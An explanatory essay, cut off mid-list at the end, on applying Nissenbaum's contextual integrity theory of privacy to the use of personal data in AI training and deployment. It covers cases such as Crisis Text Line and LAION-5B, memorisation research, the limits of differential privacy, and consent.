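# Contextual integrity as a standard for the use of people's data in AI

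## What is contextual integrity, and why apply it to AI data?

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum, now a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, introduced in a 2004 article. Under this theory, people have privacy when information about them moves according to the norms of the social setting it came from, whereas older accounts tie privacy to secrecy or personal control. Researchers have since applied the theory to websites, phones and street cameras, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose developers gather and process personal data on a very large scale.

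A visit to the doctor shows the basic idea. Patients expect a physician to keep their medical information confidential, as Nissenbaum observed in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), yet they accept that the physician may share it with a specialist. They would be shocked to learn that the physician had sold it to a marketing company. Both cases involve the same sensitive information, but the recipient and the terms of sharing are different.

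### The five parameters of a flow

A context is a social sphere with its own roles, purposes and rules, such as health care, education, politics or friendship. A context can span places, so a physician owes a patient the same confidentiality on the telephone as in the office. According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, purpose is the main thing that defines a context, even though purposes are what people argue about most. Almost everyone agrees that health care exists to cure disease and relieve pain, but people disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure.

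An informational norm is a context's shared rule about which information flows are appropriate. Some of these rules appear in statutes and professional codes, and others are unwritten habits. For example, Americans tend not to ask their co-workers what they earn, but by law they must report their own earnings to the tax authority.

An information flow is a transfer of information. To describe one fully, Nissenbaum specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) gives the example of a mortgage. The applicant is the subject, a credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the information is whatever a credit report contains. The transmission principle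 is that the applicant has signed a waiver. Other transmission principles include confidentiality, legal compulsion, purchase, need, and reciprocity (each side learns about the other).

Changing any one parameter can change whether a flow of information is appropriate. Suppose a physician sends a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, in confidence, so that the specialist can treat the patient. Each later row of this table changes one parameter of that flow.

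| Parameter changed | The flow | Verdict under familiar norms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Physician sends the patient's diagnosis to a specialist, in confidence | Appropriate |
| Recipient | The diagnosis goes to the patient's employer, in confidence | Breach |
| Transmission principle | The specialist buys the diagnosis and may resell it | Breach |
| Information type | The physician sends the patient's salary | Breach |
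| Subject | The physician sends the diagnosis of a neighbour whom the specialist is not treating | Breach |
| Sender | A priest who heard the diagnosis in confession sends it | Breach |

The salary row follows an example from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005), an early explanation of the theory. In that example, it is appropriate for patients to discuss their physical condition with a doctor, but not their pay. A norm that omits a parameter gives no clear answer. For example, "medical data is private" specifies only the type of information, so read strictly, it would keep the data from the specialist as well as the marketing company.

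The list may need a sixth parameter. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped Nissenbaum put the theory into formal logic, has urged her to add one for use, because American privacy rules for health and finance often depend on what the recipient does with the data. In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum described herself as increasingly persuaded. This matters for AI because a company that already stores its customers' messages can start training a model on them without sending anything to a new recipient, which leaves four of the five parameters unchanged. An analyst must then either attribute the change to the transmission principle, since customers handed over the messages so that the company would deliver them, or accept use as a sixth parameter.

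### Finding a breach, then judging it

A contextual integrity analysis has two stages, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) break into four steps in *Position*, a paper on how computer scientists use the theory. In the first stage, the analyst describes the flow, identifies the established norm, and checks whether the flow departs from it. The second stage, normative evaluation, is a single step in which the analyst asks whether a flow that breaks the norm is still justified.

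In one real case, Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, shared anonymised versions of highly sensitive conversations with Loris, a for-profit company, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Loris used them to create and market customer service software, and pledged some of its profits to the charity in return. Loris advertised that its AI drew on the analysis of nearly 200 million messages, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

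In the first stage, the closest established norm is the confidentiality of medicine and counselling, because people in distress write to a counsellor to get help. In the new flow, the charity is the sender, a software company is the recipient, and a commercial bargain has replaced confidentiality as the transmission principle. Anonymisation changes the type of information, which matters somewhat, but it doesn't undo the changes in actors and transmission principle. A critic quoted by Becker's drew a similar distinction, saying that "using that data to help other people is one thing" and commercialising it is another.

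Nissenbaum prescribes three layers of questions for the second stage. The first layer concerns who gains and who loses. Loris gained, and the charity stood to gain money to spend on counselling. The texters bore any remaining risk of being recognised. The second layer concerns moral and political values such as fairness, autonomy and democracy. Here an evaluator would ask whether people should supply the material for a commercial product when they are in no state to bargain over it.

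In the third layer, which sets the theory apart from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, the analyst asks how the flow affects the purposes of the context itself. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear leaks may lie to their physicians or avoid them, and so endanger other people's health as well as their own. Crisis counselling is vulnerable in the same way. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line wrote that its service saves lives because texters and volunteers trust it. The charity ended the data-sharing arrangement, though it maintained that the data had been secure and anonymous. The third layer counts heavily against the sharing if people who learned of it would write less candidly or not at all, but the money for counselling weighs more if they would carry on as before. The verdict therefore depends partly on how people would respond,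 which reflection on norms can't settle.

This layer can also override the wishes of the person the information is about. Physicians must report certain diseases to public health officials whatever the patient wants. In passages from her 2010 book, collected on a web page by the American research-network consortium Internet2, Nissenbaum explains that this departure from confidentiality is acceptable because it supports the same health care values that confidentiality serves.

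Contextual integrity favours established norms. Nissenbaum calls a departure from one a *prima facie* (at first sight) violation, and anyone defending the new practice must show that it is morally better. She admits that this makes the theory conservative, but argues that a long-standing norm usually represents a compromise among many competing interests. She grants that it may instead reflect the preferences of the powerful. Some new practices have no predecessor. For those, she wrote in 2019, an analyst can skip the comparison, describe the flow by its five parameters, and go straight to the three layers. This lets the theory cover more practices, but in these cases there is no presumption in favour of an existing norm.

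### Where the theory came from and what it rejects

The theory began as an answer to a puzzle about surveillance in public. Older accounts of privacy could not easily explain why a camera that records everyone in the street should trouble us, when anyone there can already see them. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who had argued that different spheres of life distribute their goods by different principles and that injustice follows when one sphere intrudes on another. She applied this idea to information and described two kinds of norm, one for what people may properly reveal in a context and one for how others may pass it on. Nissenbaum (2007) acknowledges that the idea was not wholly new, crediting the philosophers James Rachels and Ferdinand Schoeman and pointing to the confidentiality rules of law and medicine. She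 set out the full theory in *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2009), a book that scholars usually date to 2010.

Nissenbaum began by rejecting the division of information into public and private. A company that records ten of someone's shopping trips learns things that ten shoppers would not learn by each glancing into the person's trolley on a different day. In the lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) used the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has scraped more than 30 billion photographs from social media and other public websites. American police forces have used its service over a million times. Clearview correctly describes the photographs as publicly available, but that does not establish whether a person who posted a holiday picture for friends has any reason to accept a police database as its recipient.

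She also rejected the idea that privacy is secrecy. On her account, a patient who confides in a doctor gives up no privacy, because that flow of information is appropriate. If privacy meant keeping information secret, every useful disclosure would reduce it, and people would have to "trade" privacy for health or convenience each time they saw a doctor.

Privacy as control is the most influential of the views Nissenbaum opposes, since it underlies notice and choice. Under that approach, a company may use data once it has disclosed the use and the person has accepted it or failed to opt out. Nissenbaum does not deny that consent matters, but she treats it as one transmission principle among many. In her 2025 lecture, she complains that notice and choice reduces privacy to a single parameter, the transmission principle, and then accepts only one value for it, consent. She also objects, on more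 practical grounds, that people cannot realistically read or understand what they accept.

In February 2012 the Obama White House proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. One of its seven principles, "Respect for Context", was that companies should use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers had provided it. Privacy campaigners and technology companies both welcomed the document, though they had long disagreed about nearly everything else to do with privacy. In the 2015 article, Nissenbaum suspected that they could agree because they understood "context" differently, and she identified four interpretations of the word in the public debate about the proposal.

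If the context is a technology or platform, any flow of information the platform makes possible counts as proper. If it is a business model, each company sets its own limits. If it is an industry, companies at least hold one another to a common standard, but the information industry has an interest in keeping that standard weak. Nissenbaum defends a fourth reading, in which a context is a social domain such as health care or family life. Her example of what goes wrong when a platform is treated as the context is Google Buzz, a social network that Google built from people's email contacts. Users were outraged because they used the same email platform to write to lovers, lawyers and employers.

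A chatbot resembles email in this respect, because people ask the same program about a rash, a divorce and a spreadsheet. On the platform reading, the chatbot's maker chooses one set of norms for all three conversations. On the social reading, the norms of medicine, family and work still apply, each to its own conversation.

### Training use and deployment use

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings. Developers set these by running the program on examples, such as sentences or pictures, and adjusting the numbers until its output improves. Training use means using data to build or adjust a model in this way. Deployment use happens later, when a running system reads, stores, infers or passes on personal data while performing a task.

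Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) reports that an artist who works under the name Lapine found references to photographs from her medical record in LAION-5B, a collection of images scraped from the public web and widely used to train image generators. Her doctor had taken the photographs in 2013. The flow from patient to doctor was appropriate. At some point the photographs reached the open web, and later a scraper picked them up. These last two flows had different senders and recipients, and the first breach does not excuse the second. Someone who believes that anyone may take public information has no grounds to object to the scraping.

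Training can create another flow of data if the model memorises parts of its training data, which means storing them closely enough to reproduce them. Fortune (2024) reported that models, including some trained on LAION-5B, have reproduced medical records and personal photographs when prompted. The recipient in this flow is any user who enters a prompt that makes the model reproduce the data.

Familiar norms often fit the use of data in deployment better than its use in training. An AI agent that writes emails and fills in forms does the work of a secretary, and most people can say what a secretary may tell the dentist's receptionist and what the secretary should keep private. Training has no such counterpart. Twenty years ago, people had no settled view on whether a company should be allowed to use a million strangers' letters to build a machine that writes letters.

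Inference is harder for the theory to handle than copying or disclosure. Target, the American retailer, worked out from shopping records which of its customers were pregnant. The customers accepted that Target knew what they had bought, but Nissenbaum argues that they did not therefore have to accept it knowing about their pregnancies, because the norms for shopping lists do not carry over to what someone can deduce from them. She concedes that machine learning still strains her method. New types of information and recipients appear faster than norms can form around them, and raw signals such as mouse clicks mean so little to people by themselves that no norms apply to them.

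### Whose expectations, and of which kind?

A data contributor is a person whose writing, images, conversations or records end up in an AI system's data, knowingly or not. A data subject is the person a piece of information is about. They are often the same person. But a woman who texts a helpline about her violent husband contributes information that is also about him, and parents who post pictures of a child contribute data about someone too young to have a say. Fortune reported on photographs of children in LAION-5B. Even if the adults who posted such pictures accepted this use, their acceptance would not obviously bind the children. Asking only contributors what is fair would miss these people, whereas an analyst who specifies the five parameters must at least identify them.

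"Expectation" needs a similar division. A predictive expectation is what a person thinks will happen to their data, and a normative expectation is what they think ought to happen to it. The two can easily differ. Someone who posts on a forum today may feel certain that an AI company will scrape the post and still think it shouldn't. Another person may never have imagined this and may not mind when they find out.

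American courts ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and in the book passages at Internet2, Nissenbaum calls that doctrine a close relative of contextual integrity. A reasonable expectation can be predictive, meaning a well-founded forecast, or normative, meaning a claim that others ought to honour. The difference matters because forecasts change when practices do. Once everyone knows that companies scrape forums, nobody can reasonably predict that they won't, so on the predictive reading the companies have removed the expectation by repeatedly violating it. Google came close to welcoming this in its comments to the US government before the 2012 proposal, when it wrote that new internet services drive rapid shifts in what consumers expect.

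Nissenbaum does not always distinguish carefully between normative and predictive expectations. In her 2015 article, she treats surprise, annoyance and indignation together as signs that someone has broken a norm. Surprise shows that a prediction failed, but indignation is better evidence of a broken norm, and a well-informed contributor can feel it without being surprised. She does say in the same article that not every expectation deserves to be met, and that a theory of privacy must explain which ones do. A standard of fairness therefore has to rest on normative expectations, with predictive ones as at most a clue.

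Fairness here depends on what contributors would regard as fair. It is separate from "fair use" in US copyright law, which permits some copying of protected works without the owner's permission. A court could rule that copying a novel was fair use even if the novelist considers it theft. Lapine did not take the photographs in her medical record and may hold no copyright in them, but her complaint is about as strong as anyone's in the dataset.

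A 2025 critique, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, reports that none of the scientists who discuss the theory dissent from it, though Shvartzshnaider and Duddu think most of the work on language models misapplies it. It is easy to agree that information should flow appropriately, but a developer with a particular batch of forum posts or clinic records has to decide whether to include it and explain why to the people it came from. It is unclear whether anyone can state the norms of the forum or the clinic precisely enough to settle that decision.

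## How does contextual integrity judge the use of data for training?

Training moves a person's data at least three times. The contributor gives it to a platform. The platform passes it to an AI developer, or the developer's crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) takes it. The trained model may then pass some of it on to its users. Each transfer has its own sender, recipient and conditions, so an analyst has to judge each one separately.

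### One forum post, three flows

In an invented example, a woman with bipolar disorder posts under a pseudonym in an online support forum for patients. She writes that she has stopped taking lithium because it made her hands shake, that she hasn't told her husband, and that her sister, who has the same diagnosis, became very ill after stopping. Anyone can read the forum without an account. Two years later a crawler copies the page, and a developer trains a general chatbot on it.

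| Parameter | Contributor to platform | Platform or crawler to developer | Model to its users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | A patient | The forum's owner, if it sells the posts; otherwise a crawler | The developer, through the chatbot |
| Recipient | Other patients, the moderators and the company that hosts the forum | An AI company | Anyone who types a prompt |
| Subject | The woman, her husband and her sister | The same three people | The same three people, if the output points to them; otherwise nobody in particular |
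| Information type | Symptoms, medication and a family secret, told in a conversation | The same words, as one item in a vast text collection | Usually general facts about lithium; possibly her own words |
| Transmission principle | Mutual support among people with the same illness | Purchase, or copying whatever a program can reach | On request, for any purpose |
| Verdict under familiar norms | Appropriate | Breach | Breach if the output reveals something about the family |

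The norm breaks at the second step, even though the words haven't changed, because an AI company isn't a fellow patient and gives the woman no support in return. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about street cameras, which remove the reciprocity between passers-by who can see each other. She answers the slogan "public is public" by comparing all five parameters before and after a change, such as a court moving its paper records from the courthouse to the web.

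A defender of the crawler could reply that strangers already read the forum without posting. That weakens the claim of strict reciprocity, though most silent readers presumably have the illness or care for someone who does. The norm is unwritten, and the verdict in the table depends on a judgement about what forum members would accept.

A breach still has to go through normative evaluation. The chatbot may help other patients who ask about lithium, which serves the purposes of health care. But a developer can get information about lithium from medical textbooks, and one post adds very little to a general chatbot. If members found out and began to write less openly, the forum would lose the candour that makes it useful. The balance would be different if the forum's owner used the same posts to train a search tool for members only. The readers would still be patients looking for support, and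 the tool would serve members' purpose in posting.

### Text that anyone can reach and text meant for everyone

Many developers of large language models have treated text from the open web as free of privacy problems. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that these developers confuse text anyone can access with text its author meant for everyone.

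Sometimes the person never published anything. A widely used research collection of emails from the energy company Enron includes a message in which an employee gives a colleague the social security number of his wife, who didn't work there, so that she can be insured. Other people publish by accident, or deliberately but for a limited purpose. One programmer put a name, address and telephone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details, and researchers later extracted them from a language model. Authors can also change their minds, but if the woman in the forum deletes her post, a model trained on the earlier page may still preserve it.

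Information also doesn't become harmless just because many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, for over a year before they published anything. A hundred employees may share a company credit card number that nobody else should know. Brown and colleagues focus on the group within which people share the information, and that group has no fixed maximum size.

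"What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?" concludes that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. Developers could then adapt a model to one person's private data, provided that only that person uses the result. The paper also questions whether individuals can give informed consent on their own, since their messages contain other people's secrets.

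This is an argument from examples, so it doesn't establish how much of the web is text that its writers meant for a limited audience. Brown and colleagues admit that such text is hard to separate from the rest. Their rule also replaces norms with intentions, and the two can differ. A blogger may want the whole world to read a post and still object to training on it. Nissenbaum would call a departure from the original context a *prima facie* violation, open to justification, but Brown and colleagues want a guarantee that the data never appears outside the context its contributor expected, which leaves no room for the second stage of the analysis.

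Public reactions to real services support their narrower point that access alone doesn't make a use acceptable. Orrù, in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data ‘up for grabs’?*, describes Samaritans Radar, an app that alerted Twitter users when someone they had chosen to monitor seemed suicidal. Widespread criticism ended it within days, yet people reportedly accepted a similar service in New Zealand. The public availability of the posts can't explain the difference. Orrù proposes requiring anyone who wants to reuse public data to show that the new use fits the norms of the original setting. In the forum case, the developer would have to show this before training, instead of leaving the woman to discover the copying and complain.

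### How much do models memorise?

How contextual integrity judges the third flow depends largely on memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. Memorisation happens in the model's weights, which are its numerical settings. Extraction happens when the model reproduces the stored data in its output, and a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

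The usual test uses a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) known to be in the model's training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with the other 50. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, so a match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Some models store long texts. Cooper reports that he and his colleagues extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, over 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download. Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for such texts, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that extraction remains a risk in commercial systems.

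Other results are weaker than they look. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), but Cooper criticises its method. Its measure counted matches of only five words, and a model can write "two cups on the table" without having memorised any particular book. The researchers also generated about a hundred times as much text as each book contains, and prompted the models with detailed summaries of the passages they were looking for. The paper did find some continuous passages of several hundred words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

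A forum post is very different from a bestseller that people have copied and quoted all over the web. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter, or weight. In their experiments, models memorised data until they reached that capacity. When the training data exceeded it, they began to generalise and memorised particular examples less.

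Their estimate comes from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If it holds for larger ones, Gemma 2 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, would have a capacity of about 97 billion bits. Google trained it on 13 trillion tokens, so that is less than a hundredth of a bit per token. A model with that capacity can't store most of its training data, but it could still store a few texts completely.

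Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is also reassuring, because an automated classifier found no personal information in any of the outputs that Google counted as memorised. In the same tests, near-copies were on average about 24 times as common as exact copies, so searching only for exact copies would miss most memorisation.

The reassurance has limits. Brown and colleagues point out that software recognises secrets best when they have a standard format, such as a card number. A sentence about hiding a change of medication from a husband has no such format. They also report that models are especially likely to memorise unusual examples, and those may be the most revealing. The chance that a chatbot will repeat this woman's post is probably small, but a developer who trains it in the ordinary way can't promise her that it won't.

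### Does a model only learn patterns?

A developer might object that training doesn't transfer personal information, because a model learns how language works and passes on nothing about the woman. In *VaultGemma*, a paper on Google's small language model of that name, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) say that a model memorises attributes of its training data, and that these attributes sometimes enable it to generate the data itself. They deny that it "contains" the data in the sense of holding a copy.

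That description is compatible with memorisation. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model has memorised a passage when its weights encode the passage in a way that makes the model give it a very high probability. No part of the model has to look like a text file. If a user gets the woman's sentences by typing the right prompt, her information has reached that user, however the model stored it.

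Most posts will never appear in a model's output this way, so memorisation is only a partial answer to the objection. A fuller answer is that the developer must obtain a copy of the post before training on it. This second flow is complete before training begins, and would have happened even if the developer had then abandoned the project. Staff can search the stored collection, a thief can steal it, and another team can use it for a different model.

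For Nissenbaum, a flow passes from one party to another, and the company is a party even if no employee ever reads the post. Still, the absence of a human reader reduces the likely harm, and an evaluator should count that in the developer's favour. Search engines also copy forum pages, but they lead users back to the forum, where users see the post in its original conversation and its author can delete it.

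Nissenbaum's 2019 article suggests another reply, because it treats learning patterns as a privacy problem in itself. She describes a "data food chain" in which people derive more revealing information from less revealing information. Her simplest illustration comes from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest remarks at a party that the first person whose confession he heard was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can infer that the guest is a murderer, though neither remark reveals this alone.

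Machine learning does the same on a much larger scale. One of her examples is using patterns in one group's data to discover facts about people who were never in that group. A model trained on thousands of forum posts might learn how people tend to write after they stop taking lithium. An employer could then apply that pattern to the emails of someone who has never visited the forum. The model has learned a pattern, as the objector says, and that pattern makes the intrusion possible.

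Nissenbaum's point about Target also applies here. A company's right to hold raw data doesn't extend to everything it can infer from that data. She would evaluate each flow separately, rather than protect every piece of raw data as strictly as the most sensitive conclusion anyone could draw from it. Sometimes this will justify new limits on ordinary data. She compares such data to ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that bombers have used in explosives. The US government proposed registering people who buy large amounts because of what they could make from it.

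This last reply applies less to the woman herself than to other people, since the employer's inference harms the worker who wrote the emails. Much of what a model learns from her post, such as English grammar or the fact that lithium can cause tremors, also reveals nothing about anyone. The objection therefore shows that not every chatbot answer passes on the contributors' private information, but it doesn't justify taking the post in the first place.

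### Why technical protection doesn't settle the matter

Developers can limit memorisation with differential privacy, a mathematical restriction on how much any single record may influence the result of a computation. Brown and colleagues give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two training datasets that differ in only one record. Let A be the training algorithm, which involves some randomness, and let S be any set of models that it might produce. The algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such D, D′ and S,

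Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. If ε is 0, adding or removing the record doesn't change the probability of any result. If ε is 1, a result can be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with the record as without it. In practice, developers cap each example's effect on each adjustment of the model and then add random noise.

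The definition protects one record, but several records may contain the same secret. The sister's illness might come up in ten of them, for example, because other members replied to the post and the woman wrote about it again. With ε at 1 per record, removing one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e. Removing all ten can change it by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000, because the factors multiply.

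Suppose that training without those ten records would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that reveals the sister's illness. Under the guarantee, including one of the records could raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million, but including all ten could raise it to about 2.2%. These figures are upper limits, and Brown and colleagues note that actual leakage is often well below such limits. But a developer who promises differential privacy promises only that the chance won't exceed the limit, and in this case the limit protects the sister very little.

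A developer could define a record more broadly, as everything one person has written. That would cover all the woman's posts together, but other members' replies would still mention her sister. To protect the secret itself, the developer would have to find every passage that refers to it, but differential privacy was attractive because nobody had to identify the secrets.

Google trained the whole VaultGemma model with differential privacy, at an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. (The guarantee also adds a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality.) Sinha and colleagues tested about a million samples of its training data and detected no memorisation, whereas they detected some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

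The model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, against 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. Under the guarantee, each copy of a repeated sequence also counts separately, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For a short document included seven times, the ceiling would be e^14, or about 1.2 million, ignoring δ.

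Because differential privacy reduces accuracy, developers often train a model on web data without protection and apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on data they regard as sensitive. On ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy. Researchers who first trained on four billion web images without protection reached almost 87%, with a stronger privacy guarantee for the ImageNet data.

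In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue that calling such models private is misleading. They extend Brown and colleagues' argument to images and other kinds of data. They also warn that people may lose trust in differential privacy itself, even where an organisation applies it to everything it collects, as a census office can.

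Their main example concerns a real man, Peter W., whose telephone number the early language model GPT-2 had memorised. He had put the number online himself, in a report to the government. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with a very strong privacy guarantee and advertises the result as private. Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his telephone number, and the model correctly completes it. The company can truthfully tell him that its guarantee never covered the data from which GPT-2 had learned the number, but few people in his position would find that answer satisfying.

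Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do harm by spreading personal information far beyond the page where it first appeared, even if whoever put it online could also be blamed. Peter W. posted his own information, but GPT-2 also trained on a private chat of several thousand messages that someone had posted, probably without the participants' knowledge. They compare the model to a person who gathers someone's scattered personal details and posts them in one convenient place, which does harm even if every detail was already public. They describe this as a moral argument and leave legal liability aside. The argument is strongest where a model makes information much easier to find, and weaker where an ordinary search would already bring it up.

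Even training a model privately from start to finish would not settle whether the use of the data was appropriate. *PIMENTO* (2026), a proposal for answering queries about sensitive text, calls contextual integrity normative and differential privacy descriptive. The first concerns whether a flow is appropriate, and the second how much anyone can learn from it. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) makes the same distinction by calling the noise that differential privacy adds a "transmission property" rather than a transmission principle such as confidentiality or consent.

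In the forum example, differential privacy would make the third flow safer, and an evaluator should count that in favour of the training. It wouldn't change the second flow, because the developer would still hold the woman's post in full. It also wouldn't prevent the employer's inference, since the method is designed to let a model learn patterns that many records share.

### Sleep recordings with unknown later uses

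The forum analysis judged a known use, a general chatbot, but often nobody knows the later uses when the data is collected. The symposium report PrivaCI (2026) summarises an analysis by Jiunn-Tyng Yeh, Margot Hanley and Yan Shvartzshnaider of a foundation model for sleep. Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Developers of biomedical foundation models often combine data that people gave in different settings, for different purposes and under different terms of consent. Yeh, Hanley and Shvartzshnaider ask how contextual integrity could govern uses that nobody had in mind when the data was collected. One risk they raise is that a health model could inform an insurer's decisions.

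The summary doesn't name the model, but the published SleepFM models show how far such uses can extend. *SleepFM* describes the first, which was trained on recordings that a Stanford sleep clinic made between 1999 and 2020. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* describes a larger version, trained on data from about 65,000 people. The larger version uses one night of sleep data to predict 130 outcomes, including dementia, heart failure and death. For each, it scores at least 0.75 at ranking who will be affected sooner, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) extends the approach to movement data from wearable devices.

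In the first flow, a patient who spent a night at the clinic in 1999 gave it recordings of brain activity, heartbeat and breathing, in medical confidence, so that doctors could find out why the patient slept badly. Whatever forms the patient signed, nobody at the time could have described a model that estimates the risk of dementia from the same recordings. The information type has since changed along Nissenbaum's chain, and the eventual recipients were unknown when the recordings were made.

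Normative evaluation could still favour some of these uses. A doctor who learns earlier of a patient's risk of heart failure may be able to treat it, which serves the purposes of health care. An insurer that used the same model to raise premiums would give people a reason to avoid sleep clinics. The recordings and weights are the same in both cases, so the verdict has to depend on the recipient and the use. The higher premiums would also fall mainly on new applicants, some of whom may have supplied only wristband readings.

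Such shifts between contexts may be common in research. At the same symposium, Zihao Huang and Quinn Waeiss presented a study of 52 research proposals submitted to an ethics review at Stanford. Only 19 of the proposals discussed privacy explicitly, and 17 of the 23 information flows identified in the study crossed from one context to another. The sample is small and comes from one university, but the applicants knew that reviewers would ask about possible harms.

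An analyst who approves the use of sleep recordings for research therefore can't approve every later use in advance, because the verdict depends partly on the recipient and the use, and those aren't settled yet. Orrù's rule would require a new justification each time either one changes. A hospital could follow that rule if it kept control of its model, but the rule would be much harder to enforce once a developer had publicly released the weights.

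## Do consent and terms of service show what contributors accept?

A developer who can't work out the norms of a forum or a clinic could ask the people who supplied the data. It is easier to publish terms of service and treat anyone who keeps using the service as having agreed, and most companies do this. Both methods produce a record of agreement, but that record can serve as a standard of fairness only if it matches what people would accept once they understood how their data would be used.

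### Why asking people is attractive

Consent leaves the decision to the person it affects. An analyst who relies on norms gives everyone in a context the same answer, even though they want different things. In the support forum for bipolar patients, one member might be glad to help train a chatbot that other patients will use, and another might be horrified. If the developer asks them, one can agree and the other can refuse.

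Musicians differ at least as much. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the singer Grimes lets people make songs with an AI version of her voice, on certain conditions. It also notes that many artists oppose any use of AI in creative work. Nobody could have deduced Grimes's conditions from the general norms of the music business.

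Consent is also easier to check than a norm. A developer can record who agreed, to what wording and on what date, and an auditor can compare that record with the training data. The verdict on the forum post depended on a judgement about what members would accept, and two honest analysts could judge that differently.

Terms of service extend this to more people than any company could negotiate with individually. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025. Because the terms are published, all of them can read the same information in advance, as can journalists and regulators, who are more likely to do so. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can require companies to disclose how they use data and to follow what they disclose. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the FTC has ordered three companies that trained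 AI systems on personal information to delete both the data and the algorithms. None of the three was a large developer of language models.

A developer who relied on norms alone would give up all of this. Whether consent and terms of service provide it for AI training depends on what people know when they agree and whether they have a real choice.

### Agreeing to a risk that nobody has measured

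Suppose the developer asks the woman in the forum for permission to train on her post. To decide sensibly, she would want to know how likely the chatbot is to repeat her words. Research suggests that the risk is above zero, but nobody can yet estimate it from the research on memorisation. King and colleagues add that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data on a model.

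Consent can have value even when people don't fully understand what they are agreeing to. Most people think a patient's consent to an operation counts even if she couldn't explain the procedure. But a surgeon can usually quote complication rates from earlier operations and has a professional duty to put the patient's interests first, and she relies on that duty for much of what she doesn't understand. An AI developer has no comparable rates to quote and wants the data for itself.

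People can also knowingly accept an unknown risk, as volunteers in early drug trials do. A developer could write on its consent form, "We don't know how likely it is that our model will repeat what you wrote." Someone who agreed after reading that would have made a real choice, though many others would probably refuse.

### Agreeing on behalf of other people

A harder problem is that the woman's post is also about her husband and sister. Her agreement covers her own secret, and perhaps her shaking hands, but it's difficult to see how it could cover her sister's diagnosis.

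Requiring consent from everyone concerned would often stop the use altogether. If each member of a ten-person group chat independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to let a developer train on it, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A rule of unanimous consent would therefore exclude about two-thirds of such chats, even though nine people in ten were willing. If the developer asks only the member who uploads the chat, the other nine have no say. Friends rely on shared norms to decide what they may pass on. Most would accept one of them showing a joke to a partner, but would be angry if the same person passed on a confession.

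Redacting the other people in the data would help only if software could find every reference to them. It would also do nothing for people who are not in the data but whom a model later helps someone draw inferences about. Developers could not ask those people for consent in advance, because nobody knows who they will be.

### Agreeing to uses that nobody has thought of

Even an active, informed choice can cover less than the company assumes. When ChatGPT users shared conversations with other people, OpenAI posted the conversations on the web for search engines to index. The users had presumably meant to share with a friend or a colleague, not with anyone who had a search engine. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash.

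Consent to training is broader still. Hutiri and colleagues call it a binary choice because a contributor either permanently agrees to every future use of the model or gets no benefit from it. A developer can also train a second model on text or images that the first one produced, and nobody can then trace whose work made the second model possible.

Their proposal, from April 2026, moves the main decision to the moment when a user asks a model to produce something. The system would work in these steps:

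1. A rights holder, such as a singer or a record label, enters conditions in a shared registry. The conditions can have a time limit, and the rights holder can change or withdraw them.
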